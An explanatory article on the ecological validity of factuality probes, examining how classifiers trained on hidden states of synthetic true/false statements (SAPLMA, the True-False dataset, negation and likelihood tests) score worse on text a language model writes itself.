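# Ecological validity of probing experiments: why factuality probes trained on synthetic statements can fail on text a language model writes

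## What a factuality probe measures, and what ecological validity means

A factuality probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers want such probes partly because language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and a probe might catch errors that the wording doesn't reveal. A probe that works using only the model's internal numbers might also be evidence that the model in some sense "knows" when it writes something false.

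Experimenters trained many of these probes on sentences they built from tables and templates, and the probes scored well on other sentences of the same kind. Such a result has ecological validity, as most people now use the term, if it also holds for the text people want to check, which is mostly text the model writes itself.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is called the token's hidden state at that layer, or its activation in many papers. It depends only on the token and the text before it, including the prompt. The hidden state of a statement's last token therefore depends on the whole statement, which makes it a natural input for a probe.

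To train one, an experimenter collects texts with labels, runs each text through the model, and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The language model itself stays fixed. The simplest probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise the log loss, which charges $-\log p$ for each true statement and $-\log(1-p)$ for each false one. In geometric terms, the probe finds one direction in the space of hidden states and a cut-off point along it.

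CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, used this form to estimate whether a token belongs to an error. Each layer has two steps, and they trained a separate probe after each step, so a model with L layers has 2L probes.

A small feedforward network puts at least one intermediate layer between the hidden state and the output, for example $p = \sigma(\mathbf{v}\cdot g(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{c})+d)$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero and training sets $W$, $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $d$. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is a probe of this kind. Its boundary between true and false can be curved, and it can combine features, so that one feature counts towards "true" in sentences about cities and towards "false" in sentences about animals. However, a more flexible classifier can also fit more of the accidental patterns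 in its training data.

Training finds whatever in $\mathbf{h}$ predicts the labels, and a probe's score measures how well hidden states predict a set of labels on a set of texts. Neither formula includes truth, so the score is related to truth only through the experimenter's choice of texts and labels.

### Which errors, and whose text

The word "hallucination" covers two different failures. A factual error is a false statement. An unfaithful statement is one that a given source does not support, such as a detail in a summary that is not in the article. CH-Wang and colleagues, who study only unfaithfulness, give the example of a passage about a man who can now buy his wife a Nubian goat. If a summary adds that the Nubian is a British breed, they count this as a hallucination because the passage does not contain it, even though they treat the claim as correct. Conversely, a summary that copies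 a mistake from its source is faithful but false. There is no obvious reason to expect a probe that detects one failure to detect the other.

Synthetic data are statements or errors that an experimenter produces by a procedure such as filling a template from a table, swapping one name in a correct sentence, or prompting a model for a wrong answer. Model-generated text is what the probed model writes while doing an ordinary task, with its errors left as they occurred; some papers call it "organic". The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe only who or what produced the words. Text is on-policy if the probed model sampled it, and off-policy if it came from a person, a template or another model. Synthetic text is usually off-policy, but a falsehood that the probed model writes on instruction is both synthetic and on-policy.

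Experimenters often need hidden states for a text that already exists. They get them by forced decoding (also called teacher forcing), which means feeding the finished text through the model instead of using its own predictions to choose the tokens. A hidden state depends only on what comes before it, so forced decoding of a model's own answer, with the original prompt in front, reproduces the states the model had while writing it, up to rounding. Any problem with ecological validity therefore comes from the source of the text rather than from forced decoding itself.

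With off-policy text, the hidden states come from processing words that the model might never have generated. CH-Wang and colleagues tested a mild case by feeding responses from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained new probes on the resulting states and found no statistically significant difference in detection. So off-policy text doesn't necessarily ruin a probe, at least when the model that wrote it and the model that processes it are closely related.

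Perplexity gives a rough measure of how far a text lies from what a model would write. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means that the model assigns the text a high probability, which is not the same as the text being true.

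### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It depends on the proportion of true statements in the test set. For example, if 90% of the statements are true, a classifier that always outputs "true" has 90% accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the threshold for classifying a statement as true, usually $p = 0.5$.

AUROC avoids both. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, regardless of the mix of positive and negative cases. But because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe whose scores all come out too high on a new kind of text can have a perfect AUROC while classifying every statement as true.

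F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that really are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 has no fixed chance level, and this makes it easy to misread. Suppose that a share $q$ of responses contains a hallucination and that a "detector" answers "hallucinated" every time. It misses nothing, so recall is 1, and it is right in a share $q$ of its flags, so precision is $q$. Its score is therefore

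$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

If a fraction $q = 0.54$ of the responses should be flagged, flagging every response already gives an F1 score of 0.70. Flagging each response at random with probability $r$ does no better. Its expected precision is $q$ and its expected recall is $r$, so its F1 score is roughly $2qr/(q+r)$, which grows with $r$ and is highest when every response is flagged.

CH-Wang and colleagues report results for such a coin, tuned for the best F1, and for a simple detector that uses only the average log-probability of the tokens (the negative logarithm of perplexity).

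| Task | Share with a hallucination, $q$ | Floor, $2q/(1+q)$ | Tuned coin, F1 | Average log-probability, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Dialogue replies based on a given fact | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Restaurant descriptions from a list of attributes | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The small gaps are probably because the floor uses the share in the whole dataset, while the coin's score comes from the test portion. The score of 0.81 on dialogue is about what one gets by flagging everything, while the score of 0.64 on news is about 0.2 higher than flagging everything would get there. Without the floor for comparison, the dialogue score looks much better than the news score.

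### Two senses of "ecological validity"

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" to describe cues. An organism has no direct access to most of what it needs to know about its surroundings, such as the size of a distant object, so it relies on cues, such as the object's position in the visual field. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the property the organism needs to know, measured across the situations the organism meets in its natural environment.

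Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, gives the example of judging a person's intelligence from cues such as forehead height and vocabulary. How well a cue predicts intelligence is separate from whether people use it, since someone may rely heavily on forehead height even if it predicts intelligence poorly.

Brunswik used another term, representative design, for the conditions under which an experiment's results generalise. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, describes the double standard that Brunswik objected to. Psychologists sampled many subjects so that they could draw conclusions about people in general, but then showed those subjects a single person to judge, or a single maze, and still generalised over persons and mazes. Brunswik held that experimenters may generalise only to circumstances they have sampled, including the relations among cues. If two cues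 are correlated outside the laboratory but independent in the experiment, or the reverse, the results may not carry over.

In the 1970s, psychologists including Martin Orne, Ulric Neisser and Urie Bronfenbrenner began to apply "ecological validity" to whole experiments, results or theories. This later sense is now the usual one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines the term as the degree to which a research context is indicative of, or generalises to, real-world environments.

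Hammond fought the change for decades. He objected that "ecological validity", an established technical term, had taken on the meaning of another, "representative design", and that psychology was losing the distinction between them. His more substantial objection was that the new usage lets people call an experiment ecologically valid without saying where its results should hold, because "real world" names no particular conditions. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, take up this complaint and recommend that researchers specify the context they care about instead of appealing to the real world.

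Hammond illustrated the damage with research on "illusory correlation". In the original experiment, subjects saw pairs of words and then overestimated how often associated pairs, such as bacon and eggs, had appeared together. Researchers later used the same kind of task with test signs and symptoms, and concluded that clinicians make massive errors in diagnosis. Hammond objected that the task requires recalling how often two visible things occurred together, whereas diagnosis requires inferring something unseen from something seen. Whether or not he was right about clinicians, probing raises a very similar worry. An experimenter may record hidden states while a model processes finished sentences, then draw conclusions about what happens when it composes an answer.

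Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, disputes the objection to the newer usage. He argues that both uses are legitimate because how far an experiment's findings generalise depends on how valid its cues are in Brunswik's sense. This seems right for probes, and it makes the older sense more useful, since it helps explain how a result fails to generalise. Hammond's demand that researchers name the target conditions still applies.

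### From psychology to language technology

de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, applied the later sense to research on programs that people operate in ordinary language. They treat ecological validity as a special case of external validity (whether a conclusion holds outside its study), namely whether it holds in naturally occurring scenarios. They cite Bronfenbrenner for the idea, and not Brunswik.

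"Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces" argues that benchmark builders had prioritized the quantity of data over its naturalness. It lists five common departures from good practice: synthetic language, artificial tasks, data from people who are not the prospective users, scripts that steer what people say, and interfaces limited to a single turn.

In one of their cases, a large dataset of questions about images was motivated partly by helping blind people, but the questions came from sighted crowd workers told to stump a "smart robot". Another project collected pictures and questions from blind people, and models of the time struggled with them. The questions were often conversational or incomplete, 21% required reading text in the picture, and many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor.

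de Vries and colleagues also criticise the practice of testing each reply of a dialogue system after a history of correct turns, because the test then never includes the consequences of the system's own mistakes. Forced decoding of other people's sentences has much the same gap. Their advice is moderate. Natural data are expensive, so researchers should begin with natural test sets, which can be small, and may go on training on artificial data. CH-Wang and colleagues made the link to probes, citing this work when their own probes transferred poorly from synthetic errors to sampled ones.

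### Why both senses apply to probes

In Brunswik's terms, the features of a hidden state are cues, truth is the property to predict, and the probe's weights show which cues it uses. Training adjusts those weights according to how well each cue predicts the label in the training data. If that data is synthetic, the experimenter's procedure has created some of the correlations between cues and labels.

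Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hidden state carries two yes-or-no cues. One is related to truth and matches the label 85% of the time in any kind of text. The other reflects how familiar the wording is, and it matches the label 95% of the time in a dataset whose false statements come from random substitutions. If the two cues err independently and half the statements are true, a logistic probe trained on this dataset weights familiarity and truth in the ratio of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ to $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.7$. The probe therefore follows the familiarity cue whenever the two disagree, and it scores 95% on this dataset.

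Suppose the same probe is tested on text the model wrote itself, where the false statements are ones the model gave a high probability, and familiarity matches truth only 55% of the time. The probe then scores 55%, because it doesn't use the cue related to truth, even though that cue is as reliable as before.

The finding fails to hold outside its dataset (the later sense of ecological validity) because a cue has lost its validity (Brunswik's sense). Nobody could have detected this from the 95% score, or from a held-out test set made by the same procedure, since the artificial correlation is just as strong there.

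A high probe score on synthetic statements shows at least that the model's hidden states predict the labels of that dataset. Each stronger conclusion needs its own evidence: that the hidden states contain information the words alone do not, that this information is about truth rather than a feature correlated with truth in one dataset, that it is also present when the model writes, and that it affects what the model writes in a way that would justify saying the model "knows" something.

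## How the synthetic true/false statements were made, and how well probes scored on them

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, set out the method that many later factuality probes follow. They argued that a language model has to predict what comes after a statement, which often depends on whether the statement was true. For example, a text is likely to call "The sun orbits the Earth" an old misconception, but after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to discuss the other planets. A model that predicts well should therefore represent whether the statement it has just processed is true, and a classifier should be able to recover this from the hidden state.

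The argument is about the model's state after the statement is complete, so it still allows for the model having written the falsehood itself. A model produces one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of "Pluto is the smallest", which is a likely opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but is hard to finish correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4 finished it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false.

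### Statements from tables

To test their hypothesis, Azaria and Mitchell needed statements with clear true or false labels, covering several separate topics and facts that had probably appeared in the model's training data. They found no such collection, so they built the True-False dataset.

The statements for five of the six topics come from tables with a row for each item and a column for each property. The table of chemical elements, for example, gives each element's name, atomic number, symbol, standard state, group and one distinctive property. A fixed template turns the row for hydrogen into the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, the program picks another row at random and puts its value into the same template. If it picks selenium, the statement becomes "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If both rows have the same value, the program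 picks again.

For the sixth topic, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell used the February 2023 version of ChatGPT instead of a table. They asked it for well-known scientific facts and then for the opposite of each one. After two people checked the results, Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that either checker had questioned.

| Topic | Source of the facts | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
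| Cities | SimpleMaps | 1,458 | "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" (true) |
| Inventions | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 876 | "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language" (true) |
| Chemical elements | PubChem's periodic table | 930 | "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" (false) |
| Animals | National Geographic Kids | 1,008 | "The llama has a diet of herbivore" (true) |
| Companies | Top 200 of the Forbes Global 2000 | 1,200 | "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" (true) |
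| Scientific facts | ChatGPT | 612 | "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" (false) |

That makes 6,084 sentences, about half of them true. In the five table topics, the false claims are chosen at random, regardless of whether anyone would make that mistake. In one false sentence about animals, the whale has a tubular snout, large ears and the ability to dig up termites. Random substitution like this can leave cues other than truth in the wording.

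### The probe and the left-out topic

Azaria and Mitchell called their probe SAPLMA, short for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". They ran every statement through two models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. Both models have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They saved the last token's hidden state at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, and trained a separate probe for each of these layers.

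The probe is a feedforward network with three intermediate layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output. Training makes five passes, or epochs, over the data. Azaria and Mitchell did not tune any of these settings.

A network of this size has about 1.09 million adjustable weights and trains on only about 5,000 statements, so it might memorise them. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this by shuffling the labels at random. The probe on layer 20 of OPT-6.7b reached 86.4% accuracy on its own training data with real labels and 62.5% with shuffled labels. Five epochs are evidently too few to memorise the data, so much of the 86.4% must come from some regular relation between hidden states and labels. But the check can't identify that relation, and a probe that relied on a flaw in how the false statements were made would also have passed.

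The choice of test set is a better safeguard. For each topic, Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on the other five and tested it on the one left out, averaging over three runs with different starting weights. When the left-out topic is elements, the probe can't do well by learning which symbols belong to which elements, because its training data has no labelled sentences about elements. It must rely on something the topics share, which may be a representation of truth or a by-product of the template procedure used for five of the six topics.

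### Scores on the synthetic statements

On the left-out topics, probes averaged 0.830 using the best layer of Llama 2-7b and 0.710 using the best layer of OPT-6.7b. Guessing would score about 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell also compared these scores with several baselines.

The first baseline replaces the language model with BERT, an older and smaller model from Google. A classifier of the same design, trained on BERT's representation of each sentence, averaged 0.543. It should have scored higher if false statements had contained telltale words, so the result is evidence against the crudest cues. It is weaker evidence against subtler cues, such as how unexpected "34" is after "The atomic number of Hydrogen is", because a model has to know a good deal about elements before 34 becomes unexpected.

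The other baselines query OPT-6.7b without a probe. When Azaria and Mitchell prompted it to judge a statement, accuracy never went above 52%. They also put three or five labelled statements from the same topic into the prompt and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next token. OPT-6.7b gave "true" the higher probability throughout, so they set the cut-off at the average ratio between the two, but accuracy was still only about 54%. Finally, they compared the probability of a statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that", which gave an average accuracy of 55.9%.

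The gap between 0.54 for prompting and 0.71 for the probe is the main support for the idea that the hidden states hold information missing from the model's answers. However, the prompting comparison used only OPT-6.7b, a 2022 model that wasn't trained to follow instructions. Such a model may answer badly because of the question format, whatever its hidden states contain.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated these experiments with code that Azaria and Mitchell supplied on request. They needed the code to establish that the probe reads the last token, which Azaria and Mitchell's paper doesn't specify. The code sets no random seed, so they could not regenerate the same false statements and used the published dataset instead. They trained 20 probes per layer for each model.

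| Method | Model | Original accuracy | Reproduced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, layer 16 | Llama 2-7b | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| SAPLMA, layer 20 | OPT-6.7b | 0.710 | 0.711 |
| "It is true that" comparison | OPT-6.7b | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| Classifier on BERT | BERT | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| Prompt with three examples | OPT-6.7b | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Prompt with five examples | OPT-6.7b | 0.537 | 0.536 |

The reproduced scores are very close to the original ones, so the scores don't depend on lucky starting weights or a reporting error. But the reproduction used the same statements, so it didn't test whether the scores depend on how those statements were made.

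Probe scores varied widely by topic. Probes on layer 16 of Llama 2-7b scored 0.92 on cities but only 0.69 on chemical elements, and probes on layer 20 of OPT-6.7b ranged from 0.81 on cities to 0.61 on animals. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture, but did not test, that the models' training data contain more about cities and companies than about elements and unusual animals. That would fit their hypothesis, since a model's hidden state can't indicate that a statement is false if the model never learned the fact.

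The headline figures also come from the best of five layers, which was selected using the same test scores. Probes on the last layer averaged 0.711 for Llama 2-7b and 0.645 for OPT-6.7b.

### Sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote

Azaria and Mitchell also collected statements written by a language model. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement from outside the synthetic dataset and had it generate the next one, always taking the most probable token. They discarded continuations that made no factual claim, which left 245 sentences. Three people labelled these using web searches and agreed on almost all of them. By majority vote, 48.6% were true.

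The probes for this test were trained on all six topics of the True-False dataset and on none of the generated sentences. At the last layer, their accuracy was 0.62 and their AUROC was 0.76, while the BERT classifier's accuracy was 0.51. Because the model wrote the test sentences and made the errors in them, this test is much closer to the intended use than tests on left-out topics are. It is still narrow, since it covers only single sentences, no questions, and one of the two models. The paper's best-known figure is 0.83 for Llama 2-7b, but the paper reports no equivalent figure for text that Llama 2-7b wrote.

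When asked to mark each sentence as true or false, GPT-4 labelled 84.4% correctly, so a model with more knowledge could detect most of these errors from the text alone.

### A shifted threshold and a lost ranking

A probe's accuracy can be 0.62 because the best threshold has shifted or because its scores no longer rank true sentences above false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe gives three true sentences scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.93, and three false ones scores of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.70. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it classifies all six as true and is right half the time. But every true sentence scores higher than every false one, so AUROC is 1, and raising the threshold to 0.9 makes all six classifications correct. If true and false sentences instead had the same distribution of scores, AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold would do better than guessing.

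When half the sentences are true, accuracy at a threshold $t$ is

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(p > t \mid \text{true}) + P(p \le t \mid \text{false})\big]$$

Raising $t$ lowers the first term and raises the second, which helps if the probe has been accepting too much.

Azaria and Mitchell report that SAPLMA classified too many of the generated sentences as true, about 70%. If that share applies to the last layer, where accuracy was 0.62, the probe labeled roughly 83% of the true sentences and 58% of the false ones as true. Azaria and Mitchell therefore used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold and tested on the remaining 70%. For the last layer, the fitted threshold averaged 0.87, and accuracy rose to 0.71.

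The figures for OPT-6.7b at all five layers show how much of the problem this solved:

| Layer | Left-out topics, accuracy | Generated sentences, accuracy at 0.5 | Generated sentences, AUROC | Generated sentences, accuracy at fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.661 | 0.650 |
| 20 | 0.710 | 0.603 | 0.718 | 0.659 |
| 24 | 0.689 | 0.613 | 0.744 | 0.699 |
| 28 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.761 | 0.713 |
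| 32 (last) | 0.645 | 0.619 | 0.759 | 0.705 |

At layers 28 and 32, the probes with fitted thresholds did better on the generated sentences than on the left-out topics, so a shifted threshold seems to explain the poor accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. At layer 20, refitting the threshold recovered only about half of the drop from 0.710, which suggests that the probes also got worse at ranking true sentences above false ones. The comparison is rough, because the threshold for the left-out topics stayed at 0.5 and those probes were trained on one fewer topic.

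Even at the better layers, the probe was mediocre at ranking true sentences above false ones. An AUROC of 0.76 means that it ranks the false sentence higher in about one in four pairs of a true and a false sentence. Nobody could have worked out the 0.87 threshold from the synthetic data, so anyone who wants to use the probe this way needs some labelled sentences of the kind they intend to check.

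Azaria and Mitchell offer two explanations for the shift. The first is that generated sentences are more open to interpretation. For example, all three judges marked as false a sentence that gives Lima an average of one hour of sunshine per day, although Azaria and Mitchell note that this is true in winter. But the judges agreed on nearly 98% of labels, so ambiguity probably explains little of the shift. The second explanation is that the probe may classify any plausible sentence as true. This would be a more serious problem, because sentences built from a model's most probable tokens will usually be plausible by that model's probabilities.

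The ranking of the layers also changed. On the left-out topics, layer 20 was best and layer 32, the last, was worst. On the generated sentences, layers 28 and 32 were best and layer 16, in the middle of the network, was worst. An experimenter who chose the layer by its score on synthetic statements would have picked layer 20 and got an accuracy of 0.66 after refitting, instead of about 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell found the change in ranking perplexing and had no good guess about the cause. Probes at different layers may have relied on different cues, some of which remained more reliable than others on the generated sentences, but this experiment can't establish that.

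About 170 sentences remain after the threshold is fitted, so an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, and small differences between layers mean little. Azaria and Mitchell report a significant advantage for layer 28, but in the reproduction by Servedio and colleagues the last layer had a slightly higher AUROC (0.772 against 0.769). The advantage of the late layers over the middle one is better supported, since layer 16 scored only 0.676 in the reproduction.

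### What Azaria and Mitchell concluded, and who took it up

Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models internally represent whether a statement is accurate, and that this representation is very different from the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They proposed running SAPLMA alongside a model to mark or delete false statements before a user sees them. In the text, they cautiously write that a model "might 'know'" it has just produced a falsehood, but their title omits the "might" and refers to lying, which they did not study in their experiments.

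Azaria and Mitchell use examples to argue that SAPLMA's scores differ from sentence probability. OPT-6.7b gives "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", while SAPLMA scores them 0.03 and 0.62 respectively. This shows that the probe isn't just tracking the probability of the whole sentence, which falls with length and with rare words. It shows little about sentences that differ only in one substituted value. In the first version of the paper, from April 2023, they report that "Vaduz is a city in Liechtenstein" has a probability of 2.31 × 10⁻¹², against 6.44 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the same sentence with Belgium. The true version is about 3,600 times more probable, so in pairs like this the true sentence can also be the more probable one.

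The work was influential partly because its dataset was public, its probe was small and needed little compute, and its result suggested a use that many people wanted. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rebuilds SAPLMA as its non-linear probe, with the same three layer sizes and five epochs. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) cites Azaria and Mitchell first among the truth probes behind proposals to detect deception by finding outputs that a model internally represents as false.

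*LUMOS* (2026) adapts the method to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question with each of four answers and choosing the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on how the four answers rank, so a shifted threshold would not affect it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the method within months of its introduction and reported that it failed to generalise "in very basic ways".

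## Cues other than truth that synthetic statements offer a probe

Replacing one value in a true sentence makes the sentence false, but it usually also changes other features, such as how surprising the wording is. A feature other than truth that correlates with the true/false label in one dataset is a shortcut cue.

### How the procedure leaves cues

Random substitution produces some absurd falsehoods. Servedio and colleagues give the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model is unlikely to write on its own. A probe can classify this sentence as false using only a signal that "flying" is unexpected after "zebra". Hidden states should carry such a signal, because the model is trained to predict the next token. Servedio and colleagues also built a dataset with more plausible falsehoods to measure how much this matters.

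Fixed templates narrow the probe's task, although they don't reveal the label because true and false sentences share them. The value that differs between the true and false versions is usually at or near the end of the sentence, close to the token the probe reads, so the probe only has to detect whether the last few words fit the subject. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* describes the statements as syntactically regular, with little variation in phrasing. Training data like this rarely requires the probe to handle negation and never requires it to assess a claim in the middle of a paragraph.

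Some properties have very few possible values. An element's standard state is solid, liquid or gas, and Servedio and colleagues point out that this makes such facts easier to judge than, say, which country a city is in. A small set of values can also let a single word predict the label. If nine in ten elements in a table are solid and the rest are gases, nine in ten true sentences end in "solid". False sentences swap the two values, so nine in ten of them end in "gas". A probe that used only the last word would be right 90% of the time.

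A probe tested on a topic left out of its training can't have learned from that topic that statements containing "solid" tend to be true. It may still have learned that a statement tends to be true when it gives the usual value for a property. Azaria and Mitchell's BERT baseline was also tested on left-out topics, so its low score doesn't rule out word cues that work within one topic. Labels in some benchmarks of model errors can similarly be predicted from the wording alone.

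If the model never learned a fact, its hidden state can't help the probe judge a sentence stating it. The sentence still has a label, though, and the probe is trained to predict that label from whatever other cues are available. Doubtful labels can have the same effect. Among the scientific facts, Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses", followed by the usual list, which they note is not unambiguously true. A probe that tracked what textbooks commonly state would do better on such a sentence than one that tracked truth.

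Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data could solve this completely. Experimenters can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, which are mostly easy to verify and widely believed. Properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and contains no negation" therefore fit the labels about as well as "true" does. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by whether the animal stands on grass or sand.

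### A worked example with two features

The earlier example treated truth and familiarity as yes-or-no cues, but the numbers in a hidden state vary continuously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hidden state contains a truth feature $x_1$ and a plausibility feature $x_2$. On average, $x_1$ is $+0.5$ for true statements and $-0.5$ for false ones, while $x_2$ is $+1.5$ and $-1.5$ respectively. Both features vary independently around these averages, with a normal distribution and a variance of 1.

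Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that if two classes have normal distributions centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. Here $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and $\theta = (0.5, 1.5)$, so the best linear probe weights truth and plausibility in the ratio 1 to 3. Its score is $s = x_1 + 3x_2$, which for true statements has

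$$\text{mean} = 0.5 + 3(1.5) = 5, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.16$$

If half the statements are true and the cut-off is zero, the probe is right with probability $\Phi(5/3.16) \approx 0.94$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that used only plausibility would be right with probability $\Phi(1.5) \approx 0.93$, so the truth feature adds only about one percentage point to its accuracy.

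Now apply the same probe to text in which plausibility has a different relation to truth:

| Average plausibility, true / false | Accuracy of the 1-to-3 probe | Best a linear probe could do on this text |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 / −1.5 (synthetic statements) | 94% | 94% |
| 0 / 0 | 56% | 69% |
| −0.3 / +0.3 | 45% | 72% |

As with the yes-or-no cues, the probe gets worse even though the truth feature is as informative as before. In the third row, false statements are slightly more plausible than true ones, which is enough to push the probe below chance. Its AUROC there is about 0.43, so moving the threshold would not fix this.

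### Testing on negated statements

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth but keeps most of its words, so it is an easy way to separate truth from other features. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. They trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations from a held-out topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

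They then trained new probes on the affirmative statements from all topics plus the negated statements from one topic, and tested the probes on the negated statements from the other. The training data now included the affirmative version of every test statement.

| Test statements | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other affirmative topics | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
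| Negated facts | Other affirmative topics | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated facts | All affirmative topics and negated companies | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | Other affirmative topics | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies | Other affirmative topics | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Negated companies | All affirmative topics and negated facts | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

Without negations in the training data, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below 0.5. A shifted threshold alone can't explain this, since a probe that still ranked true statements above false ones would be right at least half the time. A probe that ignored the "not" and classified 82% of facts correctly would classify roughly 18% of their negations correctly. The actual results are in between, which suggests that the probes mixed a feature that follows the truth of a negated sentence with one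 that doesn't, and relied more on the latter.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded from the weak recovery that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But the recovery test is less decisive than the below-chance results. Only 550 of the more than 16,000 training statements, about 3%, were negated statements about companies, so misclassifying them would have added little to the probe's training loss.

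They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find truth without labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe to minimise

$$\big(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. But a probe can also reach zero loss by assigning 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. The probe at the last layer came close to this, averaging 0.968 on affirmative sentences and 0.035 on negated ones. Its loss was 0.009, but its accuracy was 55%.

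### Separating truth from likelihood

Marks and Tegmark responded to these failures by choosing statements more carefully. They used simple facts that the models very probably knew, such as which countries cities of more than 500,000 people are in, what common Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger. To address the problem with "solid" above, they also drew the country in each false statement with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true unusually often.

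Likelihood can also serve as a cue in synthetic statements. Across the statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigned to each statement. For Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95. When the statements were negated, the correlations became negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. A probe that uses only likelihood should therefore do well on the affirmative statements and badly on the negated ones.

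Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text. They took 10,000 pieces of text that weren't factual statements and ended each with either the most likely or the 100th most likely token, according to LLaMA-13B. The probes accurately separated true from false statements in the Spanish-word dataset, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the hidden states seem to contain something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

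Training on statements together with their opposites helped further. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data mainly improved accuracy on negated statements about Spanish words, a topic the probe was not trained on. The two-feature example shows how this can work. If the experimenter adds an equal number of statements whose plausibility averages −1.5 when true and +1.5 when false, plausibility no longer predicts the label overall, and the best linear probe gives it no weight. Accuracy on the training data falls from 94% to 69%, but the probe is then 69% accurate in every row of the earlier table.

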